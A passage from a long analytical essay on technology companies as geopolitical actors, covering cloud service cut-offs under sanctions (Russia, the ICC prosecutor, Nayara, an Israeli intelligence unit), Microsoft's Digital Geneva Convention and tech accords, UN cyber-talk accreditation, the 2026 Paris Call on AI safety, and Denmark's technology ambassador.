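Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle said they would take no new business in Russia but would keep serving existing customers. Duffy describes this as voluntary. The companies had strong reasons to act, including public anger at Russia, but they decided for themselves how far to restrict their services.

Two years later, the US government required companies to cut off existing customers. In June 2024 the Treasury banned American companies from providing cloud services in Russia for business-management and design software, starting in September. The ban was narrower than the break with all Russian clients that Duffy describes, but it covered much of the software that large companies rely on.

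Russian organisations struggled to replace what they were losing. In March 2022 the country's digital ministry warned that data storage might run out in as little as six weeks. Many organisations combined Russian programs with improvised fixes, and these systems ran without critical updates. In July 2025 hackers exploited weaknesses of this kind at the airline Aeroflot, which had to cancel dozens of flights. Russia needed 30,000 new data-centre racks a year, but the forecast for 2025 was 4,600. Controls on hardware exports probably also contributed to that shortage.

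Duffy argues that the sanctions hurt because every major American provider had to comply. If Amazon alone had left, its customers could have moved to Microsoft. Sanctions let a government close a whole market, which a company cannot do alone.

### The prosecutor's email

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. On 6 February 2025 President Trump responded with sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. In May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported that Khan had lost his email. Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled his address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

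Microsoft's account of what happened has changed. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but did not say who had disconnected Khan.

In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president in Britain, told Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the court, not Microsoft, had made the decision (*Oral evidence*, 2026). When an MP objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions, Milward replied, "We did", but said that the court could switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct his evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to The Register's *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*.

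The correction makes the court staff's version more likely, though the court may have agreed to the disconnection. It happened sometime in the fourteen weeks between Trump's order and the news report, and Microsoft has not announced a reversal. Trump's order made it dangerous to give Khan an email account, so Microsoft had less discretion over his mailbox than over its service to the rest of the court, which it continued.

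Washington went on to sanction other court officials. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* reports that eleven had been sanctioned by the end of 2025 and that helping them carries a maximum penalty of twenty years in prison. The broad wording of the sanctions encouraged overcompliance, and the Dutch government began talking to the court's suppliers to prevent it.

*US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 the US government sanctioned the court as a whole and gave American companies six months to wind down their business there. Reports conflict on whether the sanctions cut off software. *Tutkijat* (2026), in the Finnish newspaper Demokraatti, reports that they block services from Microsoft. But according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), the Dutch daily *de Volkskrant* found a Treasury licence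 of the same date that let American IT companies continue to supply and maintain the court's business software, with no end date. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its summary needs some caution. If the licence is as broad as Sputnik describes, a company that stops supplying such software does so by choice.

### Nayara and the European sanctions

Nayara Energy runs an Indian refinery with about 8 percent of the country's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of Nayara, according to WorldECR (2025). The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and by 28 July Microsoft had cut it off. Employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to an Indian provider for email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

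Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it could not access its own data despite having paid for its licences in full (PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025)). It also objected that Microsoft had relied on a "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions (quoted by S&P Global).

The court notified Microsoft of the case on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. Nayara then withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). The judge therefore did not rule on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services, but he allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred.

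The EU had not lifted its sanctions in those two days, so either the law had never required Microsoft to cut off Nayara, or Microsoft's lawyers had changed their reading of it. Microsoft said only that it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU (IANS's *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025)).

Washington does not seem to have ordered the suspension or the restoration. Microsoft was caught between two of its host states, and it briefly enforced European policy inside India. Nayara also had to cut production at its refinery because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

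### An Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft announced a review nine days later and hired an outside law firm. On 25 September, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) told employees that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

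Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company acted because its terms of use forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records but did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records showed that the ministry was storing data in the Netherlands and using AI services. This supported parts of the newspaper's story but did not show what the recordings contained. Smith acknowledged that *The Guardian* had sources with information that Microsoft could not get.

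The decision is good evidence that Microsoft acted at its own discretion, because no government is known to have ordered it and Israel is a close American ally. It was also narrow, since Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI translation, and helps protect Israel from hackers. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports no reversal, but it mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. If the ministry did so, the surveillance may have continued with little interruption.

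Some Microsoft employees had been campaigning for the company to cut all ties with the Israeli military. Their group, No Azure for Apartheid, dismissed the review as a delaying tactic, according to The National (2025). Microsoft acknowledges that employees and shareholders had raised concerns. This pressure probably made the company quicker to investigate, but the campaigners got far less than they wanted. Microsoft has since set up a channel for employees to report concerns about how its technology is used, anonymously if they wish.

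Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that AI engineers and researchers are themselves geopolitical actors, because their scarce skills let them bargain with their employers. Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's targeting programme in 2018 supports this view. But employees usually have to persuade managers, who make the final decision and negotiate with governments. Reis also notes signs that employee resistance has weakened as AI companies take on more military work.

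### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon workers had less success against Project Nimbus, the companies' 2021 contract, worth about $1.2 billion, to provide cloud services to Israel's government, including its armed forces. Some wrote an anonymous letter asking their employers to cancel it. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against the contract.

Google and Amazon have not published their contract with Israel. In October 2025 *The Guardian* and two Israeli-Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing leaked Israeli documents, reported that it bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their ordinary terms of use. According to the reports, a company that suspended or restricted service would face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract.

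If the reports are accurate, Google and Amazon agreed in advance not to cut off services to Israel the way Microsoft did in September 2025. They could still do it, but they would have to pay for breaking the contract. The contract protects Israel much less from the US government, because a private agreement does not override an American sanctions order.

### European alternatives and Microsoft's promises

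Dutch politicians were worried about depending on American companies before they heard about Khan's email. In March 2025 their parliament passed eight motions to reduce this dependence, including one for a sovereign Dutch cloud. After the news about Khan, members demanded an explanation from the government (Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft’s ICC blockade*). One European minister told Duffy that colleagues had always known the dependence was a risk, but "never thought the United States would be a threat".

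In April 2025, only weeks before the news broke, Microsoft had tried to reassure European governments by offering to keep a copy of its source code in a secure vault in Switzerland. Bert Hubert, a Dutch software expert quoted by NL Times, complained that such a cut-off had happened after Microsoft promised it never would.

Microsoft also promises to fight orders to cut off customers. Milward told the British MPs that it would defend government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end", and that its contracts included commitments to support them. He mentioned a new structure for overseeing its services in the EU, and Azure Local, a product that can run some programs for a time without a connection to Microsoft's cloud. He also argued that Washington had little reason to cut off an ally that buys so much American technology, to which the committee's chair replied that the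 United States had been threatening to invade Greenland.

Microsoft and its competitors now sell "sovereign" clouds. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) warns that this lets companies define sovereignty on their own terms. The paper uses Krasner's four meanings of sovereignty to separate the things a government might want. A cloud that keeps data inside the EU helps a government control what crosses its borders, but it does not keep out foreign authority if the provider still has to obey the US government.

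### What customers have moved

The court is the clearest example of a customer that has moved. In October 2025 it confirmed that it was switching from Microsoft Office to openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. By September 2026 it had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) claims that Microsoft ended the relationship because of the sanctions. ANP's version is better supported, because the court had already confirmed the switch in 2025 and a deputy prosecutor described the changes on the record.

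Office software is easier to replace than the systems that hold the court's evidence. In 2022 the court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company whose software stores and analyses evidence. It also began using a cloud archive from a Boston company. The court says little about its suppliers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this technology it has replaced.

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein announced in October 2025 that it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source software. Such moves have not yet made much difference to the big American providers' share of the cloud market.

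Even a European supplier may not be safe from American pressure. In September 2026 the Dutch cloud company ProcoliX dropped the International Criminal Court as a customer for fear of US sanctions (CNews, *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом*, 2026). A supplier that depends on American banks, customers or components has reason to obey Washington wherever it is based. Duffy expects most countries to settle for a mixture of local and foreign services. She points out that China has spent more than $150 billion on making its own chips and is still not self-sufficient.

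### A secret order from Washington

Suppose a US agency orders Microsoft to suspend a European ministry's accounts and forbids it to reveal the order. As promised, Microsoft asks an American judge to block the order. Unless the judge pauses the order during the case, Microsoft must obey it or risk punishment. If the order is lawful, Microsoft will eventually lose.

The promise is therefore most useful when the government has exceeded its powers. American courts sometimes limit sanctions. In May 2025 Eric Iverson, an American lawyer at the ICC, won temporary protection from prosecution, but it applied only to him. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three ICC judges were also suing the US government in October 2026. Even a court victory may not last, because Congress can change the law, as it did while Microsoft was fighting the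 warrant for emails in Ireland.

If the order to cut off the ministry were secret, the ministry would be in a worse position. It would notice that its accounts had stopped working, but it might spend days looking for a technical fault, and it could not join a lawsuit it didn't know about. An order to copy the ministry's data would be easier to hide. Encryption can protect against copying if only the ministry holds the keys, but it cannot prevent a cut-off.

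Israel reportedly tried to use the Nimbus contract to learn of secret orders for its data. According to the leaked documents, if a foreign country forces Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to say so, the company must pay Israel an amount based on that country's telephone code. For the United States, whose code is 1, the payment is 1,000 shekels. Both companies deny evading their legal obligations. An American judge might well decide that such a payment violated the secrecy order.

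To keep working during a cut-off, the ministry would need a recent copy of its data outside Microsoft's control and software that its own staff or a local company could run. Source code in a Swiss vault would not be enough without data centres, engineers and updates. The ministry would also have to prepare in advance, because the US government can act suddenly, as it did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models.

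### Conscience or private sanction

Supporters of refusal argue that companies share responsibility for what they knowingly help customers do. In December 2025 rights groups warned Microsoft's executives that continuing to serve the Israeli military exposed them to criminal and civil liability (Abolitionist Law Center's *Microsoft Corporation Provided with Notice of Exposure to Liability* (2025)). By this argument, Microsoft should have done far more than disable a few services. One company's refusal is also less coercive than a government ban, since the customer can usually go to a competitor.

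Opponents see these cutoffs as private sanctions that no legislature approved. Nayara called its suspension "corporate overreach". In the Israeli case, Microsoft wrote the rule, investigated the customer and decided the penalty. It let the ministry argue that its use was legitimate, but judged that argument itself, and it has published only a summary of its findings. Smith told employees that Microsoft was not a government and could choose what to sell, like any other company. Critics could reply that this is the problem, because voters can at least remove a government that imposes sanctions.

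Refusing to provide a service is easier to defend than withholding a customer's own data. Microsoft had good grounds to stop storing recordings that it believed came from mass surveillance, especially if the ministry could take its data elsewhere. It had a weaker case for locking a refinery out of its own records, even under sanctions. Contracts could deal with much of this problem by requiring providers to give customers notice, reasons and time to copy their data. Such terms would have helped Khan less, because neither Microsoft nor a Dutch judge could lift an American sanction.

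## Companies proposing rules for states

Since 2017, technology companies have been proposing rules that would bind states. A contract can limit when a provider may cut off a customer, but only rules that bind states could stop a foreign government from hacking that customer.

A company that proposes rules for states wants to change what governments may do to other countries and their citizens, whereas a company that lobbies against an AI law wants to change its own obligations. It may still have a commercial motive. Jovan Kurbalija, director of the diplomatic training organisation DiploFoundation, argues in Digital Watch's *Tech Diplomacy* (2024) that a company's sources of income predict its diplomacy. Google and Meta have a strong presence in Brussels, where the EU makes its rules; Huawei is active in Geneva's technical standards bodies; and Microsoft takes part in cybersecurity negotiations.

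### What Microsoft asked of governments

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in wartime. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Smith (2017), in *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention*, called for a treaty to protect them from state hackers in peacetime. Governments would have to:

- refrain from cyberattacks on companies and critical infrastructure
- stop hacking to steal intellectual property
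- help companies detect, contain and recover from attacks
- tell software makers about security flaws instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them.

Smith also wanted an independent organisation to investigate attacks and publish the evidence against the state responsible. Its experts would come from governments, companies, universities and civil society. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such a body might have helped Palo Alto Networks, which could have handed over its evidence and let others name the culprit.

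Smith's proposed Digital Geneva Convention would have given Microsoft valuable protection. MIT Technology Review's *Do We Need a Digital Geneva Convention?* summarizes his demands and lists a ban on targeting technology companies first. The treaty would have imposed duties on governments, while companies would have written their own principles. None of the listed demands would have held software makers accountable for selling insecure products.

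### Why governments did not agree

In April 2017, Smith (2017) wrote that a consensus was forming around his ideas. He presented them at the UN in Geneva that November, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Brad Smith* (2017). Three weeks later, a post listed on Microsoft's *Digital Geneva Convention* page described norms (non-binding standards of conduct) as a "valid and timely option" for progress toward a treaty. Jarnecki and Mott (2025), in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, write that the initiative "stalled amid diplomatic wrangling".

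The duty to report flaws would have hindered intelligence agencies the most, because they use unknown flaws to enter foreign computers and lose that access once the software maker issues a fix. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed the danger of keeping flaws secret. It spread through Windows computers, including those of British hospitals, using a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The US government nonetheless kept its right to withhold flaws, and in November 2017 it published its procedure for deciding which ones to disclose.

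A treaty on hacking would also be hard to verify. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, raised a similar problem about ceasefires in July 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Observers can count guns and follow troops, but they cannot watch computer code.

Governments disagreed about whether they needed a treaty. Russia has long wanted a binding one. The United States and its allies have preferred voluntary norms alongside existing international law, partly because they feared that a new treaty would help authoritarian governments control information. Four months after Smith's speech, a UN group of government experts failed to agree on a report. The split continued in July 2026, when the Russian delegation again stressed the need for binding agreements, according to *Substantive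 work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian association NAIIS. The EU asked states to implement the existing framework.

Microsoft was therefore asking for a kind of agreement that its home state did not want, and for limits on that state's spies. This is good evidence that the company had discretion, though it gave up little by making the proposal.

### What companies promised instead

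*Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a comment published by the Michigan Journal of International Law, predicted that Smith's "Digital Switzerland" was the part of his plan most likely to succeed, because companies can adopt standards for themselves faster than states can agree on a treaty. Companies did move faster, and in April 2018, 34 of them, including Microsoft, Facebook and Cisco, launched the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising to protect customers everywhere and not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and enterprises. Apple, Amazon and Google did not sign, but more than 100 other companies joined later.

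The promise was narrower than the one Smith had first proposed. In February 2017 he wanted companies to pledge not to assist "offensive actions anywhere". In November he still wanted them to say that they would "not help any government attack anyone anywhere" (CyberScoop, *Microsoft's Smith Adds Cyber Red Cross To His Digital Geneva Convention Call*, 2017). The final version covers only the "innocent", so a signatory can still help a government attack people it considers guilty.

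Under the American hacking programme of August 2026, a signatory that wiped a ransomware gang's server for the US government would have broken Smith's original pledge, but probably not the Accord. If the server also held a hospital's records, the company could say that it had not meant to attack the hospital.

Outsiders can hardly tell whether signatories have kept their promise. The Accord has no inspectors or penalties, and a company that helped a government hack someone would probably do so in secret. Microsoft and Cisco publicly acted in line with the promise in December 2020, when they and Google, which had not signed, filed a brief supporting WhatsApp against the spyware company NSO Group. But all three also had a commercial reason to oppose NSO, whose business depends on finding flaws in other companies' products.

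### The Paris Call of 2018

In November 2018 French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration of nine nonbinding principles that include protecting civilians, infrastructure and elections. About 50 states and more than 100 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Facebook, supported it at the start. Russia and China did not, and the United States joined only in 2021.

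Under one principle, supporters should prevent companies from hacking back for their own purposes or for other private parties. The American programme does not clearly violate this principle, because officials must approve each operation. It comes close to doing so when a company proposes attacking a gang that has robbed one of its commercial partners.

Smith's proposals had mixed success in texts that states accepted:

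| Smith's proposal in 2017 | What states had already accepted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on critical infrastructure | A voluntary UN norm of 2015 | Still voluntary |
| No hacking to steal intellectual property | US-China and G20 commitments of 2015, on theft for commercial advantage | Repeated in the 2018 Paris Call |
| Report flaws instead of stockpiling them | A voluntary UN norm of 2015 encouraging responsible reporting | No ban on stockpiling |
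| An independent body to attribute attacks | Nothing | No such body |

States had already accepted most of Smith's proposals that appear in agreed texts before he spoke, as he acknowledged. They have not adopted his most original ideas. Microsoft may have helped to maintain support for the older norms, but their continued acceptance is weak evidence that a company can write rules for states.

### Who may speak at the UN

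Microsoft opened an office in New York in 2020 to represent it at the UN. Jarnecki and Mott say the UN responded in kind when it later created a technology envoy, though they offer no evidence that the office prompted this. Such an office lets a company meet diplomats but does not give it a place in their negotiations.

The UN's current forum for cyber talks is the Global Mechanism, a permanent body that held its first substantive session in July 2026. Its rules, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, let businesses, universities and other organisations apply for accreditation, which lasts for a five-year cycle. Accredited organisations may attend the formal meetings and speak in a session set aside for them. The chair may also let them speak after the states if there is time. Their role is "strictly consultative", their contributions must be apolitical, and only states negotiate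 and decide.

A single state can block an applicant without giving a reason. The chair then has up to three months to hold informal talks about the objection, after which the applicant can get in only if the states reach a consensus. While states were designing the body, interface, a European think tank, argued that objecting states should have to give specific reasons and that a majority vote should settle disputes as a last resort. States adopted neither proposal.

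*Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied in 2026. Russia alone objected to 43, including security companies, think tanks and universities. Hakmeh and Kaspar have a stake in the dispute, since their own organisations were among those blocked. The EU diplomatic service's *EU Statement* (EEAS, 2026) counts 43 objections among 70 applicants, possibly because it includes only some of the applicants, but both counts show that states blocked more than half.

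Microsoft and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord signed Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), which protested against the objections. Signing does not show that a state had blocked them, because accredited organisations such as Access Now also signed. Fourteen organisations spoke at the session for outside organisations, for four minutes each. One was an Italian company that tests security by simulating attacks, so the rules do not exclude companies as such, but no large technology company spoke.

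Russia insisted from the start that the UN's new Global Mechanism on ICT security be wholly intergovernmental, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that some states defended the objections to non-state participants, saying that the rules allowed them and that they kept politics out of the discussions. The concern about politics has some force against Microsoft, whose lawsuits against state hackers have all targeted US adversaries, but it is a poor reason to exclude dozens of universities and civil society groups without explanation.

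Blocked companies can still send written comments and take part in the body's informal working groups, which are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. Hakmeh and Kaspar value these groups but warn that advice has less influence once states have settled their positions. They also suggest that governments include independent experts in their delegations. A company that joined a government's delegation could attend, but other states would have more reason to see it as an instrument of that government.

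States are having the same argument over the UN's convention on cybercrime. In January 2026 they failed to agree on how outside organisations could take part in its meetings. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reported in late November that the rules were still unsettled. One dispute is over whether participants may refer to the situation in particular countries. A ban would make it hard for a company to discuss an attack it had traced to a state.

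Jarnecki and Mott, by contrast, would consider giving large technology companies observer status at the UN, or even votes in some technical bodies. They argue that membership would make it easier to hold companies to account. They also suggest that companies publish regular reports on their international activities, which would not need any state's consent.

### The alliances of 2026

In February 2026 Smith announced the Trusted Tech Alliance at the Munich Security Conference. GZERO Media (2026) reports that it has 16 member companies from 11 countries, including Microsoft. The members committed to secure flows of technology across borders, ethical governance and stronger data protection, and Smith spoke of independent assessments. These promises are aimed at customers and governments worried about depending on foreign suppliers. Unlike the Digital Geneva Convention, they do not restrict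 hacking by states.

Macron hosted a second agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories:

- States: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
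- Civil society: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

A list published the next day in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI. Stanciuc notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI therefore signed even though their home state did not, but nothing suggests that the US government had asked them not to.

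Developers of the most capable models promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. All signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage.

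The declaration has no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Companies signed alongside heads of government, a stronger form of recognition than four minutes at the UN. But most of the specific duties fall on the companies, which also accepted oversight by national authorities, and no clause forbids states from using AI for hacking.

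### Are the companies neutral guardians?

In a 2017 speech, Smith promised "100 percent defense and zero percent offense". In November 2018, seven months after the Tech Accord, Microsoft won a US Army contract worth up to $480 million for augmented-reality headsets that soldiers could use in combat. Employees demanded that the company cancel it. Microsoft, like Amazon, also has a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract.

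Microsoft has responded that it has an obligation to democracies. In February 2019 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that people in democracies had elected to protect their freedom. Smith had already argued that the American armed forces should have the country's best technology, and that a company that withdrew would lose its say in how the military used it.

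This is a reasonable defence of military sales, and the headsets did not breach the Accord, which covers only cyberattacks. But a company that arms one country's soldiers because of that country's form of government has taken a side. Microsoft also stopped taking new business in Russia in 2022, although Smith had promised to assist customers everywhere. Eichensehr found the comparison to a "Digital Switzerland" only partly apt, and it fits Microsoft even less well now.

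Companies can protect users without being neutral. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the update protects a Russian hospital as well as an American one, and both benefit from the company's commercial interest in secure products. Its interests differ from its users' when protecting them is expensive or embarrassing, as when it was slow to correct its account of the 2023 break-in. Governments therefore have good reason to consult companies on which rules would make the internet safer, but not to let them speak for users.

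## Technology ambassadors

Governments can consult companies without giving them a place in UN negotiations. Since 2017 some have done so through a technology ambassador, a diplomat who represents a state to technology companies. Denmark appointed the first one and called the approach "techplomacy", a word others have since borrowed. Denmark's record helps show whether a small country can, by talking to these companies, get anything it could not get by passing laws or talking to the US government.

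### How the job differs from similar ones

A cyber ambassador deals mainly with other states, for example in the UN talks on hacking. A trade office looks for customers and investors for its country's businesses. A science attaché follows foreign research and helps universities and laboratories cooperate. A diplomat who posts on X uses a company's product to reach the public, whereas a technology ambassador might ask the company to change how the product works.

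These jobs overlap in practice. Australia has a single ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology. Denmark's foreign ministry wants its technology diplomats to press companies on privacy and child safety, but also to help Danish businesses sell abroad. An envoy may therefore have to criticise a company that their own government hopes will build a data centre in the country.

### Why a company cannot receive an ambassador

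Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, states establish diplomatic relations by mutual consent. Before sending an ambassador, a state must obtain the receiving state's approval, known as *agrément*, for the person it has chosen. The ambassador is then accredited to the head of state. The receiving state must protect the embassy and may not prosecute the ambassador, but it can declare the ambassador unwelcome at any time without giving a reason.

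A company has almost none of a host country's powers over foreign diplomats. Apple cannot protect a Danish diplomat from the California police, because Apple has to obey California law itself. It can refuse to let her into its offices, but only the US government can make her leave the country. Any immunity she has comes from a post at an embassy or consulate that the United States has accepted. A consular officer's immunity is narrower than an embassy diplomat's and covers only official acts.

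The company's home state thus controls access to it. In December 2025 the US government imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms. Breton was not a diplomat, but the government could also refuse to accept a technology envoy it disliked, regardless of the companies' views.

"Ambassador" is therefore a rank that Denmark gives its own official, much as other governments have ambassadors for climate or human rights. The rank is still useful because it shows a company that its visitor speaks for a government and can reach a minister, and shows other Danish ministries that relations with these companies are partly foreign policy. It is also evidence of recognition, one of the conditions for being a geopolitical actor.

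Giving an envoy to technology companies the rank of ambassador does not make the relationship reciprocal. Two states that host each other's ambassadors can show displeasure by recalling or expelling one. If Denmark recalled its envoy from Silicon Valley in protest, Danes would keep using Google, and Google would lose very little.

### Casper Klynge's posting

The Danish foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, announced the post in January 2017 at a Copenhagen conference on the future of the foreign service. He called it a "digitisation ambassador". According to the ministry's announcement, which the Diplomatic Portal reposted, he argued that Google, IBM, Apple and Microsoft had more economic strength and more effect on daily life than many of the countries where Denmark had embassies.

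The point about daily life is stronger than the one about economic size. Denmark keeps embassies where other people make decisions that affect Danes, and companies in California make many of those decisions. In a list the ministry published in 2024, 22 of the world's 30 most valuable listed technology companies were American and three were European.

The ambassador's duties were initially unclear (Vanian, *Denmark to Appoint a ‘Silicon Valley Ambassador’*, 2017). In May Samuelsen gave the job to Casper Klynge, a career diplomat who was then ambassador to Indonesia (The Local, *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role*, 2017). Klynge was to build direct ties with companies such as Facebook, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. He said Denmark would also continue its traditional diplomacy with countries and organisations (SBS, *Denmark ambassador for Silicon Valley*,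 2017).

His mandate was global, and his staff worked in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing, according to *Introducing TechPlomacy*. The Beijing team reflected the importance of technology companies outside the United States. Its task was different because the Chinese state controls the country's companies much more tightly, so a foreign diplomat who wants something from them may do better to ask the government.

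Klynge acknowledged in The National's *How Casper Klynge is reinventing diplomacy as the world's first tech ambassador* that he met with scepticism in his first year, but he was convinced that other countries would have to follow Denmark. The companies had no duty to receive him. They already employed people to deal with governments, and Denmark, with six million people, had to compete with much larger markets for executives' time.

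In early 2020 Klynge, who had represented his government to Microsoft, left the foreign service to take charge of the company's government affairs in Europe.

### His successors

In August 2020 Denmark chose Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard to succeed him. At 33 she became the youngest ambassador in the country's history, according to CPH Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*. She came from the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, where she had tried to get companies, governments and campaigners to work together on new technology (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *Meet the Ambassador*). Her formal task was to deal with companies and to represent Denmark in international forums on emerging technology.

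In 2021, four years after creating the post, the ministry wrote its first strategy for it. Digital Watch's *Denmark’s Tech Diplomacy Strategy* lists three priorities: responsible and democratic development of technology, technology that supports Denmark's security, and global rules based on democracy and human rights. The ministry also planned a council of outsiders to advise the ambassador.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark (2024) released a second strategy in the spring of 2024, with priorities that run until 2026. It put much more weight on war and geopolitics than the first. It mentioned a private business owner deciding whether Ukraine's army would have internet access at the front, and described technology companies as increasingly important in foreign and security policy. Its main subjects were AI and quantum technology, and the ministry planned to hire a specialist in each.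 The ministry also promised a forum where European governments and European technology companies could discuss the continent's position.

The ministry moved the ambassador's base from Silicon Valley to Copenhagen but kept a team in Silicon Valley. In *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, it presented the move as a response to changes in technology that reached well beyond California. The move brought the ambassador closer to ministers and to Brussels, where most European technology law is made, but further from the executives she was supposed to influence. The ministry's current account of its work mentions offices in Silicon Valley and Copenhagen but no longer mentions one in Beijing.

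Engtoft Meldgaard left in August 2026, after six years, to become commercial director of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish company that develops light-based quantum technology (Computerworld's *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (2026)). An organisation chart dated 21 August from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark (2026) shows Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head of Techplomacy, which is now a department listed alongside those for security policy and economic security.

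The post has had several such interim periods. It was empty for about half a year after Klynge left, and Ditte Bjerregaard, who had been deputy for two years, also served for a time as acting ambassador, according to IDSF's *Speaker Profile*. These gaps matter because the job depends so much on personal contacts.

### A working week in Palo Alto

The Silicon Valley team works from an office on California Avenue in Palo Alto. In the late summer of 2026, it was looking for an adviser to cover online platforms and the large cloud providers. According to the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *Job Opening*, the adviser would follow online safety, AI, data centres, American and European regulation, and Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The main products would be analyses and diplomatic cables (confidential reports to the ministry). The adviser would also keep up contacts with companies,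 officials and independent experts, and prepare visits by Danish ministers.

An invented week shows how these tasks fit together. On Monday the adviser reads a new European Commission decision against a social media company and asks the company's policy staff whether it will comply or go to court. On Tuesday she visits a cloud provider and asks what would happen to Danish ministries' email if Washington ordered the company to suspend it. On Wednesday she compares the answer with what the company has told two other countries' envoys and finds that it gave one of them a more reassuring answer. On Thursday she writes a briefing for a minister who wants to meet the company's chief executive, and on Friday she sends Copenhagen a cable recommending that the minister ask for the promise in writing.

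The question about email is a realistic one for Denmark. President Trump has threatened to take over Greenland, which belongs to the Danish kingdom, and Danish ministries use American software. But an envoy in California can learn only what the company intends to do. Finding out whether the US government would give such an order is a job for the Danish embassy in Washington.

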